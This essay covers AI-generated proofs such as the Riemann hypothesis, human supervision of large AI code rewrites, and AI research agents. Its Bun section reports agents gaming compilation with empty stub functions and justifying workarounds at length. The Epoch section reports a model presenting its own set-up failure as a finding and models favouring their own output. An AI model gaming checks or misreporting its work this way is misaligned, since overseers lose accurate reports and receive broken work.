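Digestion is the work of turning a correct result into something people understand, can teach and can build on. Volunteers began digesting the Riemann proof by trying to remove whatever it did not need. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that they found the final argument made up only 6.6 percent of the material. Most of the rest built tools for that argument, including established theories that nobody had yet put into Lean. Automatic trimming could remove only about 8 percent of the code, and the trimmed version never compiled.

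Rewriting worked far better. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, posted a new version he had made with colleagues and Claude. It came in a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the compact edition is more than 200 times shorter than the original and passed the same kinds of checks.

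The readable edition is about four times as long as the compact one because shortening a proof is not the same as explaining it. Someone can shorten a proof by finding a simpler idea or by squeezing the same ideas into fewer lines.

Jay estimates that the compact edition corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics. That estimate assumes the original was 250,000 pages long, the number that Alpöge called a joke. If the original was 60,000 pages, the same method gives about 310 pages. Both figures also assume that a line of the new code contains as much mathematics as a line of the old, which is unlikely after such a thorough rewrite.

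Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, wrote a guide in ordinary mathematical language with help from Claude and two other AI systems. It was 164 pages long a day after the announcement and 265 pages the day after that. The guide deduces the Riemann hypothesis from an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes. It reduces this bound to 13 hypotheses but proves none of them in full.

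On 2 December, Holtz (2026) gave a short derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, drawing on the Lean proof, Sernau's simplification and Rubinstein's guide. It also leaves a key arithmetic bound on primes unproved. Both accounts explain how the hypothesis follows from the bound, but neither fully proves the bound itself, which is where most of the difficulty lies.

This is a lot of progress for two weeks, helped by AI, which did some of the explaining, and by exceptional interest in the proof. Hundreds of mathematicians came to Jack Thorne's talk about it in Cambridge on 1 December, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years, as Torres reports. If the remaining bound depends on ideas from many specialities, the early pace could slow sharply.

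### Results that people absorbed faster

In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerned a logic problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether n yes-or-no variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three variables. Trying every combination could take 2^n attempts, so ten more variables would mean about a thousand times as much work. Faster methods existed, but the hypothesis was that the time any method needed would still grow exponentially with n.

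OpenAI's AI found a method whose running time grows more slowly than that, and the company released it with a Lean proof. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic also published a refutation, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. An internal Claude model had found the core algorithm without human input ten days before OpenAI's release.

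OpenAI published a faster way to multiply large matrices the same month. Doubling the width of two square matrices multiplies the work by 8 with the method taught in school, by about 5.2 with the best earlier method, and by about 4.8 with the new one. Outside researchers have since proved independently that the new method works, according to Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. In November OpenAI added an AI-generated proof that no method can make the work grow more slowly.

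In May, AI disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years. Mathematicians who had worked through the result wrote a companion paper to explain it.

### Why were some proofs easier to absorb?

The new methods for 3-SAT and matrix multiplication are algorithms, and disproving a conjecture usually means constructing a counterexample. People can run an algorithm on small cases or examine a counterexample, see what each part contributes, and look for a simpler one. The Riemann hypothesis is a claim that something never happens, so a proof of it doesn't give people a single object to experiment with.

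This can't be the whole explanation, because one of the year's harder results to absorb also involved constructing something. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow could "blow up", meaning that some quantity becomes infinite in finite time. OpenAI announced on 8 September that a smooth flow can. Hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had posted related work with Alpöge, and both projects used Lean, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026).

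Three results announced on 20 November allow a better comparison, because Alpöge worked on all of them. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks them by how well people had digested them. (Terence Tao is a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles.)

| Result | What people could read | How clear the strategy was |
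|---|---|---|
| Blowup for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction | A readable paper and a Lean proof | Clear enough for a readable proof |
| Blowup for the Navier–Stokes equations without an outside force | A rough paper and a Lean proof | Broadly clear, and one that experts had expected |
| The Generalized Riemann Hypothesis | A Lean proof only | Still to be extracted from the code |

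The Navier–Stokes proof needed a better write-up, but experts could already see its strategy. A computer constructs an approximate solution that blows up, and mathematicians then prove that an exact solution lies close to it. Readers who recognise a strategy only have to learn what is new in the proof.

It also helps if someone has already understood the proof and can explain it. In September Alpöge and Buckmaster had announced an earlier Euler result, for a fluid under an outside force. They had spent weeks reworking arguments that came partly from AI, and Buckmaster explained the main ideas to Tao by phone. Their approach, which Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed, can be outlined quickly. The method is to add a small, rapid ripple to a flow, let the flow amplify it until it dominates, then add a finer ripple and repeat.

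Tao expects Alpöge to help digest the Riemann proof in a similar way. But Alpöge can explain only the parts he understands, so other specialists will have to work out the rest.

The length of the code matters less when mathematicians already understand a proof of the theorem. Anthropic reports that Claude took 11 days to write the first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which came to 13 million lines. That is nearly as long as the original Riemann proof, but mathematicians had understood a human proof of Fermat's theorem since the 1990s and didn't need to learn it from the code.

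A readable paper helps only if it matches the proof that the computer checked. Torres describes a study by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result did not match the written one. Readers of such a paper could spend months on an argument that no computer has checked.

### Is a proof that nobody understands really a proof?

*After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) argues that people want a proof to be logical, meaning a chain of valid steps that a machine can check, and intelligible, meaning that it shows people why a statement is true in terms they can share and use elsewhere. A genuine proof is both. The two used to go together because nobody could write a very complicated logical proof without first grasping the ideas behind it. AI has separated them, so OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result gave an answer but not yet an explanation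 that people can understand and use.

In a later article, *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede extend the argument to Alpöge's result. They point out that proofs normally mean people don't have to take a claim on trust, because anyone can in principle check the argument. A formal proof partly preserves this. Anyone with a suitable computer can check it, but they have to trust the software instead of following the reasoning.

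Arguments that people can understand can still be unreliable, as De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge. Mathematicians could rely on Alpöge's argument but could not read it. On the day he announced his result, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a readable 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, who had not used AI. An expert had already spent months on the draft, but within about eight hours Vakil had heard from readers who had found problems in it with the help of AI models, according to Torres. Mathematicians therefore could not rely on it.

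The dispute is partly about the word "proof". The Lean and Mathlib communities call Alpöge's result a proof, but they also look forward to people explaining its new ideas. Everyone in the dispute can accept that the theorem is true and that people don't yet understand why. The more important disagreement is about how much such a theorem is worth.

A machine's proof is useful even before anyone understands it, because mathematicians can already use the theorem, much as people can rely on machine-checked software without reading the proofs. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) points out that mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". Now that the hypothesis has been proved, those results hold without that condition.

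One example is a test for prime numbers that Gary Miller published in 1976. It takes at most about 106,000 simple checks for a 100-digit number, but nobody could guarantee its answer without assuming a version of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. A programmer can now rely on that guarantee without understanding the proof of the hypothesis. The practical gain is small, since mathematicians have had another efficient test that doesn't need the assumption since 2002. When the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted, many results about how hard other problems are immediately lost their support because they had assumed it.

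But using a theorem this way gives people only its conclusion, and for some problems they care more about the methods. Tao gave Navier–Stokes as an example a few days before OpenAI's announcement. Engineers and weather forecasters already know how well their fluid simulations work, so a theorem about blowup would not change much for them. Mathematicians valued the problem largely because trying to solve it could lead to further advances. Tao worried that a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil it for that purpose.

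Whether human understanding is the bottleneck depends on whether people want to understand the proof or only use the theorem. Suppose that finding a proof takes two months and understanding it takes another three years. A machine that found the proof instantly would bring understanding only about 5 percent sooner, but people could start using the theorem two months sooner.

### Choosing what to understand

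The mathematician Daniel Litt has used the thought experiment of a library that holds a correct proof of every theorem to consider what would be left for people to do. A mathematician would never need to prove anything again, but she would still have to decide which questions were interesting, find the right books and understand them. Choosing would become much harder, because nearly all the theorems in the library would interest no one.

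OpenAI's release of 377 results in October, most of them from a single prompt each, was a small step in this direction. A seminar that studied one result a week would need more than seven years to cover them. Even checking had fallen behind. Buzzard noted in November that nobody had yet run the strictest tests on many of the results.

In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, his lecture to the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao called for rewarding the digestion of proofs over being first to prove a theorem. Mathematicians have traditionally given the most credit to whoever is first, which can encourage people to publish before the explanation is ready. Alpöge and Buckmaster released their September work much earlier than planned because of outside events. Vakil posted Masullo's draft a year ahead of schedule.

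Releasing a proof early can also help people understand it. If Alpöge had kept the Riemann proof to himself until he could explain it, Sernau, Rubinstein and Holtz could not have started when they did. It would make sense to reward explanations without discouraging people from sharing results they don't yet understand, for instance by giving separate credit to the person who explains a proof.

Many mathematicians seem willing to adapt. Avigad (2026), in *The Future of Mathematics*, finds their responses to AI generally positive, even though they expect their daily work to change. The Riemann hypothesis is famous enough that people will explain a proof of it whatever the rewards are. New rewards for explaining proofs would make more difference to the hundreds of lesser-known results, which may otherwise sit unread in a repository even though they are correct.

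## How much machine output can one person supervise?

In May 2026 one engineer supervised AI agents that wrote a million lines of working code in 11 days, far more than he could have read. He could do this because computers did most of the checking. When people have to check the output themselves, they fall behind much sooner, and the whole job can then go only as fast as they can check.

### The arithmetic of a human step

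Amdahl's Law shows how much a human step slows a project down. If people do a share s of the work and machines speed up the rest k times, the whole project speeds up by

1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and 20 of those hours are work that only a person can do. If machines do the other 80 hours of work 100 times as fast, that part takes 0.8 hours. The whole project then takes 20.8 hours, so it gets done about 4.8 times as fast.

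| Share of work people do | Machines 10 times as fast | Machines 100 times as fast | Machines instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

With a human share of 20 percent, making the machines another ten times faster would raise the speed-up only from 4.8 to 4.98. Halving the human share instead would raise it to 9.2. Running several projects at once doesn't help much, because each still needs 20 hours of somebody's attention.

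The formula treats the human share as fixed, but AI can also create work for people. If someone in the example has to spend ten extra hours checking the machines' output, the speed-up falls from 4.8 to 3.2.

Someone who combines results from many tools also has to think about how those results affect one another. Going from 10 tools to 50 raises the number of possible pairs from 45 to 1,225. Somebody has to know which pairs matter, even if most of them never do.

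A shared standard makes this much easier. If every tool reads and writes the same format, 50 tools need only 50 connections. This lets the tools exchange data, but their results may still conflict. Even if the drug team's three tools shared a file format, the team would still have to decide how much toxicity to accept in return for stronger binding.

### A million lines in 11 days

Jarred Sumner created Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), he describes how he used Claude to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust. At peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once and wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. The AI cost about $165,000, and Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude, so he has an interest in the project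 looking good, though the code is public.

Just reading the million new lines at 500 lines an hour would have taken Sumner 2,000 hours, or about a working year. He read some of them next to the originals and relied on other checks for the rest.

The most important safeguard was Bun's existing test suite, which was written in a third language and so could run on both versions of the program. On one operating system, the tests made almost 1.4 million individual checks. The Rust compiler, which turns code into a program that can run, also rejects many of the memory mistakes that occurred in the old version. It produced a list of about 16,000 errors for the agents to fix. Finally, two copies of Claude reviewed each piece of code that another copy had written. They saw the code but not the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to find faults in it.

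Sumner concentrated on the process that produced the code. At one point the agents were replacing faulty functions with empty ones to get code to compile, and writing long comments to justify their workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within hours. That one instruction dealt with a mistake that could have appeared in hundreds of files, so the amount of supervision needed depended more on how many kinds of mistake the agents made than on how many lines they wrote.

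The agents also interfered with one another. About two minutes after Sumner set them to work on all 1,448 files, some were shelving or discarding others' changes. Sumner banned every agent from using the commands that caused the clashes. The ban worked like a shared standard, so he did not have to consider each of the 2,016 possible pairs among the 64 agents.

Sumner reports 19 known errors that these checks did not catch, where the new version broke something that used to work. His team has fixed all of them. Most involved code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, the old program carried out a necessary step inside a debugging check. Rust leaves such checks out of the finished program, so the step disappeared too. Someone reading the two versions side by side could easily have missed it.

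GitHub, a company that hosts software projects, used agents to rebuild the software that runs its Copilot coding agent. The new version has more than 800,000 lines of code and took about 14.5 weeks. Stephen Toub, who led the project, explains in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) that a rewrite of this size was not affordable before agents. He estimated that it took about $120,000 in AI spending and roughly three weeks of his own time, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026).

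Toub's colleagues reviewed the work and built the parts that connect it to other software, as Jovanović (2026) explains in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, but no human read all of the new code. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the team submitted the work in 128 batches. If those batches contained all the new code, they averaged more than 6,000 lines each. The team replaced one component at a time while continuing to release the product, so it did not have to trust all the new code at once.

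In both projects, the old program showed what the new one should do. Willison (2026) quotes an account of a smaller project, a rewrite of part of the Ladybird web browser, in which the developers required the new version's output to match the old version's byte for byte. Agents produced about 25,000 lines in two weeks, and the developers found no new faults.

Engineers can sometimes supervise large amounts of machine-written code without a good test suite. Mike Krieger of Anthropic moved a program to a new language over a weekend, producing 165,000 lines. He ran seven realistic tasks on both versions and treated every difference as a bug. In its guide to such projects, Anthropic (2026) recommends also running the tests on deliberately broken code to check that they catch the errors.

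New software has no old version to check it against. Engineer's Codex points out that there may be no objective way to judge how an app should feel or whether it needs a particular feature. Even in a rewrite, agents tend to miss the old program's hidden behaviour, as the agents at the Brazilian bank did when they broke requirements that nobody had written down.

### What a proof leaves unchecked

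A formal proof can cover every case, not just the ones somebody included in a test. Such proofs used to take a great deal of work. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries.

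The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. The team automatically turned these tests into mathematical statements that no input of up to 64 megabytes can cause a memory error, and Claude proved them. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

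OpenNET puts the length of the proofs at about 180 million lines, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) mentions a billion. As with the Riemann proof, nobody has to read them to know they are valid.

A library can pass this check and still give wrong answers. Photo-editing software, for instance, could be free of memory errors and still turn every picture upside down. The proofs also cover only what the test programs do with a library, running one task at a time on a RISC-V processor, which few laptops have. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, which compresses data, follows the published standard, but most software has no such standard.

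Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, more of the difficulty lies in deciding what to prove and what to assume. Engineers at the company Succinct ran into this when they used Claude to translate a paper into Lean. They report in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that the main human bottleneck was comparing the definitions and theorem statements with the paper by hand. They spent most of their time making Claude's definitions clear enough to read.

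### When reviews pile up

Bun's 11 days ended when Sumner made the Rust version the main one, but checking continued afterwards. In *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, Lockwood (2026) counted the open proposals for changes from the project's bot, which he treats as a rough measure of Claude's contributions. They rose from 1,277 on 9 July to 2,475 on 27 July, a net increase of about 67 a day. By then Bun had gone 11 weeks without an official release, its longest gap since at least 2022.

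The backlog shows that agents can suggest changes faster than a project deals with them, even if it has an excellent test suite. Some of those proposals may have been duplicates or not worth accepting, and it makes sense to be cautious after replacing an entire program.

A person can supervise an enormous amount of machine work if very little of it needs her attention. People had far less to review in another part of the same project, where Sumner's team ran fuzz tests on the parts of Bun that read code and data files. After 100 billion runs, the tests had led to only about 15 proposed fixes, which people reviewed.

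In *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025), Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, reported signs of a similar backlog in records from more than 10,000 developers. Developers on teams that used AI heavily completed 98 percent more code changes, but reviews took 91 percent longer. AI use was also associated with 9 percent more bugs per developer. These are correlations, and the AI tools of 2025 were much weaker than today's. Better tools could make fewer mistakes, but they could also produce even more code to review.

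### Building on unchecked results

People who can't keep up with checking may start using unchecked results. *Managing Verification Debt* uses the term "verification debt" for the checks that people still have to do before they can rely on a claim, method or result. A correct result can still carry this debt if people haven't finished checking it.

An untested idea creates debt when people stop treating it as speculation and use it to support something else. If the drug team chooses a compound because of an unchecked toxicity estimate and then plans a trial around it, an error in the estimate could undermine both decisions. Small risks also add up. If a plan depends on ten unchecked results, each with an independent 95 percent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 60 percent.

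The length of an AI's answer is a poor guide to how long it will take to check. An expert may quickly check a long summary of familiar work but need days to investigate an assumption in one short sentence.

Checking is hardest outside one's own field, because a newcomer doesn't know which mistakes to look for. A toxicologist may see at once that an estimate is unreliable for an unusual kind of compound, while a specialist in trial design might have to study toxicology before suspecting a problem. A fluent explanation can make this worse, because she may feel that she understands the subject. As people specialize more narrowly, more of the results they need will come from outside their own fields.

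Software engineers face this problem too. Danjou, for example, released a program in Rust even though he can't write the language. He could judge whether the program did what its users needed, but he would have had to rely on tests, colleagues or other AI systems to find subtle faults in the code.

Asking several AI agents the same question is a weak check if they all rely on the same sources or on one another's answers. *Managing Verification Debt* recommends keeping a map of which claims depend on which evidence and assumptions, with a named person responsible for checking each important claim. At certain points, the project would stop until someone had either done the outstanding checks or accepted the risk.

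The map would help a team find everything affected when a published result is revised or withdrawn, as happened with some of the mathematical results that OpenAI released in October. But nobody has tested the proposal, and the map would take time to maintain. AI could draw most of it, though people would still have to confirm that it was right. If they approved claims without examining them properly, the map could make a weak argument look well supported.

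### Does adding a person improve the result?

Human review helps only if people correct more mistakes than they introduce. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better on its own. Combinations lost the most when the task was to make a decision, and did better when it was to create something.

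People and AI working together tended to do better than either alone when the people were better at the task than the AI. When the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the results worse.

Suppose an AI is right 90 percent of the time and its human supervisor is right 70 percent of the time. If she replaces a random fifth of its answers with her own, accuracy falls to 86 percent. To improve on the AI, she has to overrule it mainly when it is wrong, which is difficult if it is better at the subject than she is.

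The AI systems in those experiments were far less capable than current ones, so the average loss may not apply today. But the problem may have become more common, because AI now outperforms people at more tasks. In most of the experiments, the person and the AI also had the same task, so the results are weaker evidence about supervisors like Sumner, who set the goal, designed the checks and left individual lines of code to the agents.

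People may also check less carefully when they trust a tool. *Managing Verification Debt* describes a 2025 survey of 319 knowledge workers in which those with more confidence in generative AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking. That can be sensible if the tool is reliable, but it becomes a problem when people bring the same confidence to a subject where the tool makes more mistakes and they are less able to notice them.

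### Why is a drug harder to check than code?

Code is easy to check when a reliable test of correctness already exists and can be run quickly and often. Sumner's team ran Bun's tests on 135 versions of the program in about a week, and each failure gave the agents something specific to fix. Running 135 two-year clinical trials one after another would take 270 years.

Most software tests give the same result every time they run on the same code, but patients' outcomes vary much more. Suppose 20 percent of patients recover without a new drug and 30 percent recover with it. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, a trial would need about 290 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A smaller trial could easily miss the drug's benefit.

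Unlike the Bun rewrite, a new drug also has no earlier version to check it against. Researchers can compare AlphaFold's predictions with protein shapes that other scientists have already measured, but nobody knows what a new compound will do to patients until some of them have taken it. Mistakes are also harder to undo. Anthropic notes that engineers can delete a failed rewrite and start again, but a doctor can't take back a harmful dose.

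Some laboratory work is closer to code. A machine that measures how strongly thousands of compounds bind to a protein can give quick and fairly consistent results. But a drug has to do more than bind to a protein, so a person still has to decide how much a good result matters.

In a field that depends on slow experiments, waiting for results may limit a project's speed more than supervision does. Suppose waiting for experiments takes up 20 percent of the original schedule and human supervision 5 percent, while machines do everything else 100 times as fast. The project becomes 3.9 times as fast, and eliminating the time spent on supervision would raise that only to 4.8. But a supervisor can oversee other projects while she waits for an experiment, so her attention could still limit how many projects a laboratory runs at once.

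## How well can AI systems combine specialist findings themselves?

If people can't keep up with what AI tools produce, AI systems could do some of the choosing, checking and combining instead. They have a large advantage over people, because a company can copy a trained system and all the knowledge in it. But in tests so far, they have been better at carrying out set tasks than at interpreting results or picking out the important ones.

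### Why copying changes the burden of knowledge

Every new chemist has to learn chemistry from the beginning, however many people already know it. But a company can train an AI model once and then run as many copies as it has computers for, each with all of the original's knowledge. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that the research group Epoch AI estimates up to nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models.

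One AI model can also cover many fields. Jones's circle of knowledge helps to explain why companies would build such broad systems while people become narrower. A person in his model stops learning when the extra income from one career no longer covers the extra cost. If N copies could all use the same education, it would be worth continuing until

β × N × income per copy = ε × E

With the earlier example values of β = 1 and ε = 2, the optimal breadth of training is proportional to N. If one person would choose to learn 1 percent of the circle, the owner of a hundred copies would choose to train them on all of it. This assumes that the cost of training rises with breadth for machines as it does for people, and that running more copies doesn't reduce what each one earns. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly true, but copying would favour breadth under weaker assumptions too.

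A copy still has only the information the original had when training ended, so it has to look up later discoveries, or the company has to train a new model. Copies working on different parts of a project also gather different information, and one copy doesn't have another's findings unless a person or a piece of software passes them on.

AI systems can also consider only a limited amount of text at once. On a large project they have to work from summaries, which may leave out details that matter.

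Finally, no company can train a model on knowledge that nobody has written down. A technician may know that a certain reaction tends to fail on humid days but never have recorded it. The Brazilian bank's agents ran into the same problem.

### Kosmos

Kosmos, a research system from the company Edison Scientific, deals with limited context by keeping a shared record. A scientist gives it a dataset and an objective. In each cycle it runs up to ten tasks, with some agents analysing data and others searching the literature. It adds summaries of their results to the record, which it uses to choose the next tasks. After up to 12 hours, it writes three or four reports. In an average run, its agents execute 42,000 lines of code and read 1,500 papers.

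To measure its accuracy, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, asked expert scientists to check 102 statements from three reports. The experts tried to confirm each statement with their own analysis or literature search, without seeing the code or paper that Kosmos had relied on. They judged 79.4 percent of the statements accurate. The table separates statements based on data, statements based on the literature, and "synthesis" statements that interpret the two together. (The counts follow from the published percentages.)

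| Type of statement | Checked | Accurate | Share accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 55 | 47 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 28 | 23 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis | 19 | 11 | 57.9% |

Synthesis was the least accurate of the three, and the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But with only 19 statements, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 77 percent.

One run of Kosmos shows how synthesis can go wrong even when the analysis is right. Kosmos analysed brain chemicals from mice that researchers had allowed to cool, which protects the brain from injury. It reached the same main conclusion as the researchers' own unpublished study, that the cooled brains were recycling more of the building blocks of DNA and RNA. It also concluded that the brains were probably not making more of them from scratch. The data couldn't settle this, because they showed only the amount of each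 chemical at one moment, not how fast the brains were making it.

Academic groups who worked with Kosmos estimated that a full run did about six months of their research. But they would still have had to check each of its synthesis statements, and checking those requires knowledge of both the data and the literature.

### Have newer systems improved?

Current models are much better than those of 2025 at predefined scientific tasks. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) cite Terminal-Bench Science, a collection of 70 tasks from real research, such as running simulations and fitting models. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, scored 22 percent, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 65 percent. Gusev and Bernal Neira therefore warn against treating any measured failure as a lasting limit. But the benchmark doesn't separately score how well models combine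 findings, so that ability may not have improved as quickly.

A larger experiment suggests that interpreting results is still harder for AI agents than reproducing them. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes how 35 laboratories ran 936 agents for 12 weeks. People supplied the hardware, budgets and topics, and the agents wrote studies, posted them on a shared server and reviewed one another's work. When agents audited headline findings by recalculating them from the saved output files, they reproduced every one they tested. But in 68 percent of the 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, the agents treated this as proof that no effect existed, even though a study too small to detect a real effect would have given the same result.

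The agents were also poor at judging papers from the text alone. At a journal the agents ran, referees caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. Checks that used the underlying data were more informative. When a guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them, about half of the major criticisms overturned the paper's main conclusion.

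The agents did not build much on one another's work either. Chains of citations between their papers were no longer than chance would produce. Their largest topic was continual learning, how an AI system can learn new things without forgetting old ones. Only 20 percent of their 125 studies on it introduced something new, such as a method or a benchmark, compared with 90 percent of 166 papers by humans.

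That comparison favors the human papers because leading conferences had already selected them. When two AI judges compared agents' papers with ordinary human preprints, the preprints scored only 0.39 points higher for novelty on a ten-point scale.

### Picking out what matters

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether AI could do its employees' jobs by giving six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, in another issue of *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models met 65 percent of the criteria that Epoch applies to its staff. Both models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding, than at work that needed judgement.

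In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models, instead of the result of its own set-up mistake. Someone who combined this finding with other results would have had little reason to doubt it.

Epoch tested newer models in November. Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent. The best score had therefore risen quickly, though the two rounds of testing may not be fully comparable.

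In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. That would be a serious fault in a system that combines specialists' findings, even if it understood every field, because it could reject a specialist's better result in favour of its own.

Two other tests suggest that models are weaker at finding new directions than at carrying out research. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test in which models tried to match a training technique from a recent paper by human researchers, which the models had never seen.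 The models' best attempts achieved 15 percent of the technique's improvement.

Training may help AI systems judge ideas. Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, describes a survey in which 6,749 scientists rated AI-generated ideas based on the scientists' own papers. AI judges agreed only weakly with the scientists' ratings. But a fairly small model trained on those ratings did up to 27 percent better than leading models, and was about as consistent as human peer reviewers. Matching the ratings doesn't make a model's judgments correct, however. The scientists favoured ideas that resembled their own, and a model trained on their ratings would probably favour those ideas too.

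### How swarms of agents divide and merge work

Gusev and Bernal Neira of Purdue University also ran their own experiment with swarms, large groups of agents working together. They gave ordinary coding agents a research area, access to papers and software, and an instruction to keep making progress, but no scientific ideas. The agents chose the problems and started further agents to work on them. An agent with no memory of the work then reviewed each result. Models from one company also checked work done with another company's models, which made the reviews more independent.

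Within weeks, thousands of AI agents produced material for 45 potential papers in five areas of optimisation and physical science, including 22 complete drafts. The subscriptions cost $800 a month. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they checked, but estimated that a full review would take them months.

They roughly estimate that turning the results into papers took more AI output than finding them, partly because they had asked for five fresh reviewers at every stage of a paper and for more rounds of review until no major problem remained. Still, this suggests that machines also have to do extra work to coordinate. Copying gives agents the same starting knowledge, but they still have to fit their new results together.

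*A Society of Researchers* (2026) argues that swarms without institutions duplicate effort and tend to follow the crowd. It proposes organising agents into laboratories with grants, peer review, conferences and a shared memory. A person would invite proposals instead of assigning tasks. The 936 agents already had some of these institutions, but controlled trials showed that institutions need careful design. When agents could see one another's scores, they followed an early leader instead of exploring.

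### Joining methods from separate fields

One of the Purdue topics combined quantum computing and optimisation. Interior-point methods are a standard way to find the best solution to a problem with many constraints, such as planning a factory's production. They involve solving large sets of linear equations, which a quantum computer might do faster. The agents concluded that in the hard cases they studied, the main obstacle was often loading the data into the quantum computer and reading out the answer, rather than solving the equations. If so, solving the equations faster would help little.

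Reaching that conclusion took knowledge of both fields. But the people who set the topic had already decided that the two fields belonged together, and they had not finished checking the agents' results.

General models are also starting to do work that once needed a specialised biology tool. OpenAI reported that 35 of 322 proteins designed with GPT-6.2 attached to their targets in laboratory tests (Linford, 2026, *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab*). A laboratory still had to make and test the proteins.

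The strongest example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge announced in November 2026. He steered Claude towards a way to adapt a known method, and Claude then combined results from across number theory. A computer could check that every piece fitted, but no program can check in the same way that a drug team's toxicity estimate and trial design fit together. An AI system that could combine those reliably would arguably no longer be narrow.

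### What if everyone relies on the same adviser?

Copying an AI system also copies its mistakes. If three independent reviewers each have a 20 percent chance of missing a flaw, the chance that all three miss it is 0.8 percent. If the reviewers are copies with exactly the same blind spots, the chance is 20 percent. Real AI reviewers fall in between. In one test that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, nine AI judges made the same errors so often that they were worth only about two independent ones.

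Researchers who all consult one system may also start to approach problems the same way. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* explores this with a simulated community of 100 research teams. Each team makes 20 yes-or-no choices, such as whether to test a drug on a certain animal, and the value of each choice depends partly on other choices. A team has the expertise to explore only 5, 10 or 15 of them by itself.

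In each round, a team copies its most successful neighbour, tries changing one choice itself, or asks an AI adviser. The adviser can help only with the ten choices that involve computing. Teams keep a change only if it improves their results.

The simplest adviser recommends that everyone adopt the computing choices of whichever team is currently doing best. This reduced the variety of approaches by 25 percent on average. Whether it improved the final results depended on how closely the teams' computing choices were tied to their other choices.

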